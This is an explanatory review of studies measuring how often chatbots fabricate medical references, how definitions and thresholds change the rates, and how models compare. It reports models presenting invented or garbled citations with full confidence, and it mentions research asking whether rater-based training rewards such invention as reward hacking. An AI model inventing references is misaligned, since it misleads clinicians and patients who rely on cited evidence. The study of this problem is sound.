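# How often chatbots fabricate medical references, and what predicts it

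## What is a fabricated medical reference, and why do chatbots produce them?

A medical reference identifies a particular publication by giving its authors, its title, and where and when it appeared. A fabricated reference has the same form but matches no real publication. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model can write a reference the way it writes any other sentence, by predicting likely words, so the reference can look plausible even when no such paper exists.

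A clinician who reads that a drug lowers the risk of stroke in older patients can open the cited trial, check the patients' ages and the dose they took, and decide whether to act on the claim. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work*, therefore holds authors responsible for the accuracy of their references and expects them to vouch that each one supports the statement beside it. *Citing Medicine* (Patrias, 2007), the style guide of the US National Library of Medicine, adds a stricter rule that nobody should list a document they have not seen. The medical literature already contains many references that authors copied from other people's lists, mistakes included. A chatbot that answers from memory writes references without opening any document.

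### The parts of a reference

Some parts of a reference are required because they identify the item uniquely, and others are optional but helpful. The table lists the parts of one of Patrias's sample references, to a real 2005 paper on blood pressure and dementia, and adds the two identifiers that the sample lacks.

| Part | In the sample | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Petitti DB, Crooks VC, Buckwalter JG, Chiu V | Credits the work and narrows a search |
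| Title | Blood pressure levels before dementia | Names the subject and serves as a search phrase |
| Journal | Arch Neurol (*Archives of Neurology*) | Shows where the paper appeared |
| Year | 2005 | Dates the evidence |
| Volume and issue | 62(1) | Leads to the right issue of the journal |
| Pages | 112-6 | Leads to the right place in the issue |
| DOI | None in the sample | Opens the publication as a link |
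| PMID | None in the sample | Opens the paper's record in PubMed |

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code made up of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/182. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* explains that when someone opens a DOI as a link, a central service looks up the code and redirects the browser to the object, usually a web page. A PMID is the number of one record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, which holds citations and abstracts. A PMCID looks similar but identifies a full-text article in PubMed Central, a separate archive, according to the archive's *PMC FAQs*.

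The parts of a reference overlap, so a reader can usually recover from a single mistake. If the year is wrong, the reader can still find the paper by its title. But the title has to be exact. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, point out that replacing a title word with a synonym, though harmless in ordinary prose, makes the title less useful for searching and for identifying a particular work. An error in an identifier is even harder to recover from, because one wrong digit leads to a different paper or to nothing, and a reader can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

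### Accurate, inaccurate and invented

A chatbot's reference can be accurate, inaccurate or fabricated. An inaccurate reference cites a real publication but has at least one wrong detail, such as the year or the PMID. A fabricated reference cites a publication that doesn't exist.

In April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short papers on medical topics for a general audience (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). They prompted it to include at least three references to papers in Medline, a large index within PubMed, with a PMID for each. Two researchers searched Medline, Google Scholar and the Directory of Open Access Journals for every reference, and the team checked seven parts: authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and PMID.

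They reproduce one of the answers as a figure. Two of its references, to Chen et al. and Kwon et al., are invented. A third, to Telfer et al., has the right authors, title and journal, but the year, volume, pages and PMID are all wrong. A reader can find the Telfer paper in a minute or so by searching for its title, but not by entering the PMID. No search will find the Chen or Kwon papers, but their references look just as plausible, so someone who spot-checks the list by looking up the Telfer title may well trust the other two as well. None of the answer's references was fully accurate, which was not unusual, since only 8 of the 115 references in the whole experiment were real and correct in all seven parts.

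Some references are hard to classify as either inaccurate or invented. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) put questions from orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5 and found titles that combined parts of two similarly named studies. Such a title could count as an inaccurate reference to one of the studies or as a reference to nothing, and researchers use different rules to decide. They also define "hallucination" differently. Some apply the word only to invented references, while others use it more broadly. Bernstein and colleagues, for instance, also applied it to real studies that PubMed does not index.

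### How a language model writes a reference from memory

*A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes how language models work. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, up to a cutoff date. That collection includes scientific papers and their reference lists, so the model learns what a reference looks like, which surnames go with which subjects and which journals publish on dementia. After training, the model has a very large set of tendencies but no file of bibliographic records.

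Suppose a user asks for evidence on blood pressure and dementia, with references. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the request and the text so far, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process.

1. A surname from dementia research comes first, because such surnames often open references on this subject. Say it is Petitti.
2. Crooks is a likely second author if the model met the two names together often enough in training. If it did not, several other names from the field fit about as well.
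3. The title begins "Blood pressure levels". The words "before dementia" would complete the real title, but "and cognitive decline" reads just as naturally.
4. *Archives of Neurology* suits either title.
5. A year, a volume, a page range and a PMID fill the remaining slots, since a reference without them would look incomplete.

The procedure never checks whether the parts belong together. If every choice happens to match the real paper, the reference is accurate. If only the numbers differ, the result is a reference like the one to Telfer. If the title differs, the reference may describe a paper that nobody wrote, but with the names of a real researcher and a real journal.

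The references that models produce fit this account well. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They describe the fabricated references as "assembled from real components". One model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97% of the time but the author list only 52% of the time. Typically, the model got the first author right and made up the rest, as we would expect from a process that reproduces the frequent part of a pattern and fills in the infrequent part.

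The journal name is the part of a fabricated reference most likely to be real. When Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that did not exist. But 57% of the invented book chapters from GPT-3.5 and 19% of those from GPT-4 were attributed to books that did not exist. A likely reason is that there are far fewer journals than books, and each journal's name appears often in reference lists.

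Fabricated references follow the same patterns outside medicine. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venues paired with titles they never published, author lists that match no paper but include surnames from the right field, and titles that nearly match a real one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of invented citations in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives an example from research on the inner workings of AI models. The reference credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 paper on "Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". Neel Nanda is a known researcher in that area and published related work in 2023, but no paper with the full title exists.

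Chatbots get the numbers in a reference wrong more often than the words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the PMID was the most common error, followed by volume, pages and year, and Walters and Wilder likewise found most mistakes in the numbers and dates. Knowing about dementia doesn't help a model work out whether a study appeared in volume 61 or 62 unless it has learned the exact figure. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that when the journal was wrong, the volume and pages were often wrong too, which makes sense if the model generates each part of a reference from the parts before it. A working identifier is also weak evidence that a reference is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references were valid but belonged to unrelated articles.

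### Is prediction the whole explanation?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed next-word prediction as a plausible cause but said the cause was unclear. Walters and Wilder argued that if ChatGPT relied on prediction alone, one might expect all its references to be wrong, but many are right. They suggested that ChatGPT may copy references exactly when it recognises them and invent them when it doesn't.

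Prediction can also produce correct references, which the objection seems to overlook. If the same reference appeared in thousands of lists in a model's training data, the correct continuation is also by far the most likely one, so the model will reproduce it word for word without a separate copying mode. Chatbots also invent more references on less-studied subjects, which supports this explanation.

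Walters and Wilder argue against another proposed explanation, that fabrication comes from errors and inconsistencies in the training text. They say Google Scholar also works from untidy text but has never fabricated references at such high rates. That seems right, probably because Google Scholar indexes documents instead of composing them. They allow that untidy sources could explain some wrong dates, since one paper may have separate dates for its preprint, online posting and final publication.

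A third possibility is that models repeat invented references already in print. Topaz and colleagues could test this because 50 of their 69 passages had carried an invented reference in a published paper. The models almost never repeated these references. The titles they made up bore little resemblance to the invented titles in the papers, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases.

The same process produces accurate and invented references, so both are presented with equal fluency and confidence, as Sharpton and colleagues stress. Language models can nonetheless signal doubt. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 about one in seven. In both cases, the stated reason was that the model could not supply reliable bibliographic details. The other 24 models rarely or never declined, and Opus 4.8 still invented about a fifth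 of the references it did give.

### Memory-only and search-enabled answers

A database such as PubMed, by contrast, stores each paper's authors, title, journal and numbers together in one record, and a search returns existing records or nothing. A result may be irrelevant, or its record may contain a typing error, but the search does not assemble a new paper out of several old ones. A language model has no equivalent of the empty result, because there is always some next token. It produces a statement that it found nothing only if those words are themselves the likely continuation.

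Chatbots can now answer from memory, using only what they learned in training, or look things up while they write. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested memory-only answers about neurological intensive care by disabling retrieval and telling GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to give references from training data only. When ChatGPT searches, it typically rewrites the user's question as one or more queries, sends them to a search provider, reviews the results and may then send narrower queries, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. For example, a question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at the protein CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025".

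The model still writes the final answer, including the reference list, one token at a time. The text it is continuing may now include the real record, which makes the correct details much more likely but does not guarantee them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt bibliographic data while processing the results. Sharpton and colleagues add that a model can find the right source and misread it.

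Readers often cannot tell whether an answer came from a search or from the model's memory. ChatGPT may search without being asked if a question seems likely to benefit from current information. OpenAI's page says only that answers using search "may include citations", so an answer without links may still have used search. The list of sources can also be hard to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the "Sources" button had in some cases moved into a menu behind three dots. A reference with authors, journal and PMID looks the same whether it came from a database record or the model predicted it.

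Researchers have the same difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues collected 2,736 references from the ordinary paid version of ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026. The chatbot could search the web without being asked, and the researchers neither controlled nor systematically recorded when it did, so they could not tell how much web search had contributed to the references.

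## How do studies count invented references, and why do their rates disagree?

Unrecorded web searches are only one reason two counts can differ. Most studies follow the same steps. Researchers write a set of medical questions, put them to one or more chatbots and copy out the references. They look for each reference in PubMed, Google Scholar, CrossRef (a registry of DOIs) and on publishers' sites. They then sort the references into classes and divide the number in one class by a total to get a rate.

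De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, asked four free chatbots for ten articles on each of three subjects and made each request three times. They checked each reference by trying its DOI first and, if that was missing or broken, searching for the exact title and the authors' names. They took the official details from Scopus, a large commercial index, and used Google Scholar and then ResearchGate only for papers that Scopus lacked.

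A checker who can't find a paper can't be certain that the chatbot invented it. The chatbot may have garbled the title of a real paper, the database may not cover the journal, or the checker may have given up too soon. Studies that search fewer places will therefore tend to report more invented references.

### What counts as invented?

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) write in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that studies are hard to compare because researchers ask for references in different ways, check different numbers of details (from three to more than seven), and define hallucination differently.

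Studies define a hallucinated reference in several ways. Bernstein and colleagues used a broad definition that includes real studies missing from PubMed. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers about the skin disease rosacea, includes only references with no corresponding publication and counts inaccurate ones separately. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* includes references with any error, which gives a rate of 55.0%, compared with 28.3% for invented references alone. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, required two of three details (title, first author and year) to be wrong, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (2026) uses nearly the same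 rule.

The table applies these rules to four references. The first is the Telfer reference from the previous section, a real paper cited with the wrong year and numbers.

| Rule for "hallucinated" | Telfer | Real paper, wrong first author and year | Real paper, correct details, not in PubMed | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publication found | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two of three details wrong | No | Yes | No | Yes |
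| Any error | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nonexistent, or not in PubMed | Only if the PMID belongs to no paper | No | Yes | Yes |

All four rules count a nonexistent paper as an invented reference, but they differ on real papers cited with errors. The choice of rule therefore matters most for a chatbot that makes many small mistakes.

Studies of references in published papers disagree in the same way. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no source matches all its essential details: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education, counts a reference only if it contains provably false information and a search fails to find the work, so missing details alone are not enough. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looks only for titles that do not exist, so it does not count a real title with made-up authors. It also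 accepts a title that several other papers have cited, even if it finds no record of the work. That rule helps avoid miscounting obscure reports and old books, but it would also miss an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

The ranking of reference-checking tools can depend on how a study scores real works cited with wrong details. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested such tools on 2,526 references, some real and some deliberately corrupted, and a different tool came first when they changed this scoring. They note that conferences and journals have not agreed on a definition of an invented reference, and call for a common one.

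### The Reference Hallucination Score

In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024) graded each reference from 0 (no error) to 11 instead of calling it real or invented. They chose the score's seven items after consulting two senior librarians and 23 physicians.

| Item | Points | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 2 | Misspelt, incomplete or nonexistent |
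| Authors | 2 | Any name missing, misspelt or nonexistent |
| Journal | 2 | Missing, misspelt or nonexistent, or did not publish the paper |
| DOI | 2 | Missing, wrong or leads to another paper |
| Date | 1 | Missing or wrong |
| Web link | 1 | Missing, broken or leads to another paper |
| Relevance | 1 | Prompt's keywords absent from the title, abstract and paper's keywords |

The researchers gave six tools the same ten prompts, each asking for ten references and telling the tool to search PubMed first, whether or not it could. Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, answered that it could not understand the request and gave no references. The other five tools were asked for 500 references in total and gave 465.

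| Tool | References supplied (of 100) | Wrong titles | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 | 82 | 11 |
| Bing | 70 | 46 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 95 | 41 | 7 |
| Elicit | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| SciSpace | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Bard | 0 | – | – |

These figures are out of date, since they describe tools as they stood before July 2024. They also are not fabrication rates, because a real paper listed without its DOI, its link and one of its co-authors scores 5 points. Elicit and SciSpace, which specialise in finding scientific papers, got every title, author list and journal right. Most of their errors concerned relevance, because about six in ten of their papers lacked the prompt's keywords.

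The column of wrong titles comes closest to a count of invented references. An invented paper always has a nonexistent title, so ChatGPT 3.5 invented at most 82 of its 100 references. It may have invented fewer, because a misspelt title also counts as wrong.

Later researchers adapted the score and changed its scale. The neurocritical care study grades references from 0 to 3, where 3 means completely fabricated. De Caro and colleagues count errors in five details and give an untraceable paper the full 5 points. A score of 3 therefore means a fabricated reference in the neurocritical care study, but a real paper cited with three errors in De Caro's.

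### What is the rate a share of?

De Caro and colleagues asked chatbots for 360 references in March 2026 and received 128 that were correct in every detail checked, or 35.6% of the number requested. The chatbots returned only 273 items, and 83 of those were books, videos, websites and other things that were not journal articles. The same 128 references make up 67.4% of the remaining 190 articles. The lower rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a request will work, and the higher one to someone who already has a list of articles.

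The same 190 articles give two very different error rates. The team found at least one wrong detail in 62 of them (32.6%), but there were only 22 (11.6%) that it could not trace to any real paper. Both rates exclude the other 83 items, which the team set aside before checking.

When a model declines some requests, its fabrication rate also depends on whether a study counts fabrications as a share of references or of requests. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, so its rate was about 20% of the references it gave but about 10% of all requests.

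Some error rates are based only on the real references. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and made errors in 43% of the real ones. These rates can't be added together, because the second applies only to the 45% of references that were real. Real references with errors made up about 19% of the total, so about 74% of all the references were invented or contained errors.

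Rates also depend on the unit counted. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, for the details of 931 known papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. If errors fell at random across the eight or so details in each reference, only about a quarter of the references would have been entirely correct, so errors evidently cluster in the same references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts conference papers that contain at least one hallucinated reference. Its checkers stopped at the first one they found in each paper, so its figures can't be converted into a share of references.

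### How much can a matching threshold change?

Checking thousands of references by hand takes too long, so large studies use a program to compare them with real records. The program needs a threshold for how closely a reference must match a record to count as real. A 2026 audit of ten commercial models shows how much the measured rate of invented references depends on that threshold.

The audit covered 101 topics in biomedicine, artificial intelligence, climate science and structural engineering. It tested the models from memory only, asking for either the most influential papers on a topic or the most significant recent ones, and repeated each request three times. The models, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 69,557 references. A program searched for each reference in CrossRef and two open research indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored how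 closely it matched the most similar record. References that scored 80 or more counted as real, and the other 29,028 (41.7%) counted as hallucinated.

The audit then sorted the hallucinated references into bands by score. For each band, the last column of the table shows what the overall rate would be if references in that band and those above it counted as real.

| Score | The audit's label | Share of hallucinated references | Overall rate if accepted |
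|---|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% | – |

Only 6.0% of the references labelled hallucinated resembled nothing in the databases. Lowering the matching threshold from 80 to 65 cuts the hallucination rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%, but for GPT-5-mini only from 11.4% to 9.3%. Haiku's rate is therefore about five times GPT-5-mini's at a threshold of 80, but about two and a half times at 65.

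The order of the models changes too. GPT-5-nano falls from second best to fifth, Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth to last, and Llama 4 Scout climbs from ninth to sixth. The audit's table contradicts its text, which says that the top three and bottom two models stay the same at either threshold.

The looser threshold is not necessarily the right one, because a program that measures resemblance will often give a high score to an invented title that is close to a real one, such as "Blood pressure levels and cognitive decline" in the previous section. It may also give a low score to a real paper whose subtitle the chatbot left out.

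The audit describes its strict rates as "conservative upper bounds", meaning that the true rates are probably lower. Its evidence is a validation check that found real publications for about 10% of the references labelled hallucinated. If that share holds throughout, about 2,900 references were wrongly labelled and the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 37.6%. This supports a much smaller correction than the fall to 17.4%. If most of the 58.3% labelled "probable real" were real, the check should have found publications for far more than 10%.

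The check doesn't rule out a true rate above 41.7%, because the program can also accept an invented reference that looks enough like a real one. If more than about 7% of the 40,529 accepted references were invented, the wrongly accepted references would outnumber the wrongly rejected ones, and the true rate would be higher than the reported one. The strict rate is probably closer to the true rate than the loose one is, but it includes badly garbled references to real papers as well as invented references.

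One way to estimate how often a program mistakes real references for invented ones is to run it on papers written before chatbots were common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* does this with large collections of manuscripts. The share of references without a match stayed fairly steady until late 2022, and the study treats that level as its method's error rate, so only the rise after that date can be evidence that chatbots invented references.

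### Who checks, and how many answers?

People also make mistakes when matching references, and a second checker can catch some of them. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two specialists scored all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 286. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. De Caro and colleagues used three checkers who did not know which chatbot they were judging.

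A single medical student checked each answer for Bernstein and colleagues, who acknowledge that this could have let errors through. One public health nursing specialist checked the references in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*. Even when two checkers agree, both can be wrong, because people who search the same databases will miss the same papers.

A harder problem is that references in the same answer tend to be good or bad together. When De Caro and colleagues asked ChatGPT about vaccination against human papillomavirus three times, the first two answers contained 12 exactly correct references in total and the third contained one. They call this "hallucinatory drift", a loss of consistency over repeated requests. But they opened a new guest session each time, so ChatGPT should not have had access to its earlier answers. More likely, one of the three answers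 happened to be bad.

This makes small studies less precise than they look. Grok-4 invented 50 of its 100 references in the neurocritical care study. For a share *p* of *n* independent references, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, that is 50% plus or minus 9.8 points, or about 40% to 60%.

But the references came from ten answers, one per topic. The shares invented in those answers were 0, 90, 90, 80, 70, 60, 40, 30, 30 and 10%. If we treat each answer as one observation, the standard deviation is 32.7 points and the standard error is 32.7/√10, or 10.3 points. With only ten values, the multiplier is 2.26, so the interval becomes 50% plus or minus 23 points, or about 27% to 73%. The estimate from these 100 references is about as precise as one from 23 independent references.

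The grouping also weakens the comparison between models. GPT-5.3 invented 27 of its 100 references, against 50 for Grok-4. If all the references were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* allows for the grouping and gives a *p* value of 0.069, which is too weak to establish that Grok-4 was worse.

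De Caro and colleagues also repeated their analysis treating each of the 36 requests as one unit, and still found the differences between chatbots. But each chatbot answered requests on only three subjects, so the result may not apply to other subjects.

### What to check before comparing two rates

A reader should check which model and version each study tested and whether the model could search. The reader should also check what the researchers counted as invented, what total they divided by to get the rate, where and how they looked for the references, and how many separate answers they collected.

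Two results for Grok, both from March 2026, differ widely. In the neurocritical care study, 73% of Grok's references contained an error and 50% were invented. In the study by De Caro and colleagues, 11 of its 82 references to articles (13%) contained an error and none was invented.

The two studies' error rates differ partly because they counted errors differently. The first counted wrong volume and page numbers as errors, while the second did not check them and also left out eight items that were not journal articles. Neither difference can explain why one study found that 50% of references were invented and the other found none. The first study used the paid Grok-4 with search switched off. The second used a free version, which the study describes as part of the older Grok-2 family. That version was almost certainly searching the web, since one of its answers listed only real papers published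 in 2026. The studies also asked about different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to search.

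## How often do chatbots invent medical references, and do newer models do it less?

In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT invented about half of its medical references. Some counts from 2026 are below 10%, and De Caro and colleagues found no invented articles from Grok. The models changed in those three years, but the studies also differed in their questions, definitions and use of web search. The most useful evidence on whether newer models invent fewer references comes from studies that gave old and new models the same test.

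### The counts of 2023 and 2024

In April 2023, when ChatGPT still answered from memory, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had it write 30 short medical papers. It invented 54 of the 115 references (47%), made errors in another 53 (46%), and got 8 (7%) right.

Gravel and colleagues, at two Montreal hospitals, asked ChatGPT 20 questions taken from published medical studies. It invented 69% of its references and made errors in 8 of the 18 real ones, according to *Medical writing*, a summary by the McGill University Health Centre. Of the invented references, 95% used the names of authors who had published on a related subject, or named a recognised body such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Walters and Wilder's survey of earlier work gives the model as GPT-3.5 and the total as 59 references, so 10 of the 59 were both real and free of errors.

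Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write literature reviews like those first-year college students write. The 42 topics ranged from e-cigarettes to Stonehenge, and most were not medical. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. For journal articles, the main kind of medical reference, the rate fell more steeply, from 73% to 18%. Both models invented 70% of their book chapters, though they cited only 33 chapters between them.

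Chelli and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the inclusion criteria from each of 11 published systematic reviews about the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons that steady the shoulder joint. They then compared the papers the chatbots returned with each review's own list. Their hallucination rates may include some real papers because they used a two-of-three rule to classify papers as hallucinated.

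| Chatbot | References supplied | Hallucinated | Also in the original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 55 (39.6%) | 13 (9.4%) |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 34 (28.6%) | 16 (13.4%) |
| Bard | 104 | 95 (91.4%) | 0 |

Chelli and colleagues report 471 references, but the chatbots supplied only 362 of them. The other 109 are probably the references in the original reviews.

GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 39.6% to 69% across the four studies, although the model was nominally the same. The rates for early ChatGPT in Walters and Wilder's survey vary even more. Athaluri and colleagues found that ChatGPT invented 17% of 178 medical references, while Wagner and Ertl-Wagner found that it invented 64% of 343 radiology references.

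In both studies that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 fabricated a smaller share of its references, but the gap was 37 percentage points in Walters and Wilder and only 11 in Chelli and colleagues. The latter, a study of shoulder research, had so few references that an 11-point gap would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if every reference were independent, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was an improvement.

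These old figures still circulate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), from November, notes that newer models invent fewer references, but the rates it quotes for chatbots are the 47%, 55% and 18% from 2023. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, published in October, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) reported that more than 80% of ChatGPT's references were hallucinated. However, they had collected the answers in August and September 2024, mostly from GPT-4o mini or an unrecorded version. The rate also depends on whether duplicates are counted. ChatGPT invented 125 of 177 references (71%) with duplicates included, or 125 of 154 (81%) with them removed.

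### Old and new models on the same test

The widest comparison across generations is the memory-only test by Topaz and colleagues, in which 26 models dating from March 2023 to May 2026 filled in references removed from biomedical passages. The table shows the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic and the strongest ones tested from Google and xAI. The remaining answers named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it.

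| Model | Released | Invented | Declined | Real paper, working identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 76.6% |
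| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50.6% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 40.2% | 0.2% | 49.0% |

OpenAI's models clearly improved, but not steadily. Their fabrication rate fell by about 25 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, stayed almost level for the next year and a half, and then dropped by more than half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

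Anthropic's Opus 4.6 invented slightly more references than the older Sonnet 4.5, but it described real papers far more accurately. Its author lists were correct in 78.7% of references with working identifiers, against 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. As a result, 54.6% of all its answers were correct in every field the team checked, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate in the table only because it declined so often. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply, compared with 18.6% for Opus 4.6, so its lower overall rate isn't evidence that the newer model recalls the literature better. Declining is still useful, because a refusal wastes less of a reader's time than a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

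Topaz and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive for several reasons. They collected between 382 and 1,378 answers per model, and three models completed only part of the set. Newer models were also trained on later text, so some of the improvement may come from training data that includes more of the relevant papers, rather than from better recall. The team counted a reference as fabricated when its title did not match any indexed paper closely enough, so a real paper with a badly garbled title could count as fabricated.

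None of these problems seems large enough to explain a fall from 61.2% to 14.5%. Any unusual difficulty in the passages would have affected every model.

### Small models and large ones

A model's size can matter more than its release date. Mistral Small, from March 2026, invented 71.4% of the references in the same test, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo had three years earlier. Ministral 3B, a very small model from December 2025, invented 98.4% and never gave a real paper with a working identifier.

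Larger models did better in every family for which Topaz and colleagues tested more than one size.

| Family | Smaller model | Invented | Larger model | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | GPT-4o | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss | 20b | 89.2% | 120b | 78.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 32.7% | Sonnet | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash | 76.7% | Pro | 50.6% |
| Llama 4 | Scout | 81.4% | Maverick | 48.1% |
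| Qwen3 | 8B | 91.7% | 235B | 76.1% |

This makes averages over a year's models hard to interpret. The five models from 2026 together invented 35.3% of their references, which looks like modest progress. Without Mistral Small, the rate is about 24%.

It also means two people who use the same brand of chatbot may get very different reference lists. According to Walters and Wilder, the free version of ChatGPT in August 2023 ran GPT-3.5, which invented 55% of its references, while GPT-4, which invented 18%, cost $20 a month.

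### When a newer model does worse

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a memory-only audit of ten commercial models, Naser (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two developers. The table gives the share of references that fell below each of the matching thresholds discussed in the previous section, the strict one of 80 and the looser one of 65. The first two rows compare model generations, and the last two compare model sizes.

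| Models | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini | 45.3% → 11.4% | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% → 56.8% | 19.2% → 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 49.4% → 33.5% | 18.0% → 11.8% |
| GPT-5-nano → GPT-5-mini | 23.3% → 11.4% | 17.8% → 9.3% |

Each change goes in the same direction at both thresholds, but the sizes differ. OpenAI's improvement shrinks from 33.9 points to 7.4, and Haiku's rise shrinks from 8.0 points to 3.6.

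GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references than GPT-4o-mini in response to the same prompts (3,555 against 7,824). It gave 406 that failed the strict test, compared with 3,542 from GPT-4o-mini, but it also gave about a quarter fewer that passed. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when their confidence is high. If so, part of the improvement comes from withholding uncertain references, as it does for Opus 4.8.

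Naser offers three possible explanations for the rise in Haiku but can't choose between them. Anthropic's safety training may have changed how the model handles requests for references, the training data may have contained fewer bibliographic details, or the company may not have tested this ability and so missed the decline. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* examines the more general idea that training on evaluators' ratings could reward invention, since an evaluator who doesn't check references will rate an invented one as highly as a real one. If so, a more capable model won't necessarily invent less, because that also depends on what its developer rewarded.

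Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini ranked in opposite order in two tests. In Naser's audit, GPT-4o-mini invented references at a lower rate than Haiku 4.5. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 invented 32.7% of references and declined 14.9% of requests, while GPT-4o-mini invented 83.4%. The tasks were very different, since Naser told the models to list at least eight papers and Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit a passage. No experiment has shown which difference between the tests reversed the order.

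Naser's audit covers mostly small, cheap models and deliberately excludes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Only 25 of its 101 topics are biomedical. The audit is good evidence that a new version can be worse than the old one, but it provides little evidence about the strongest models a clinician could use.

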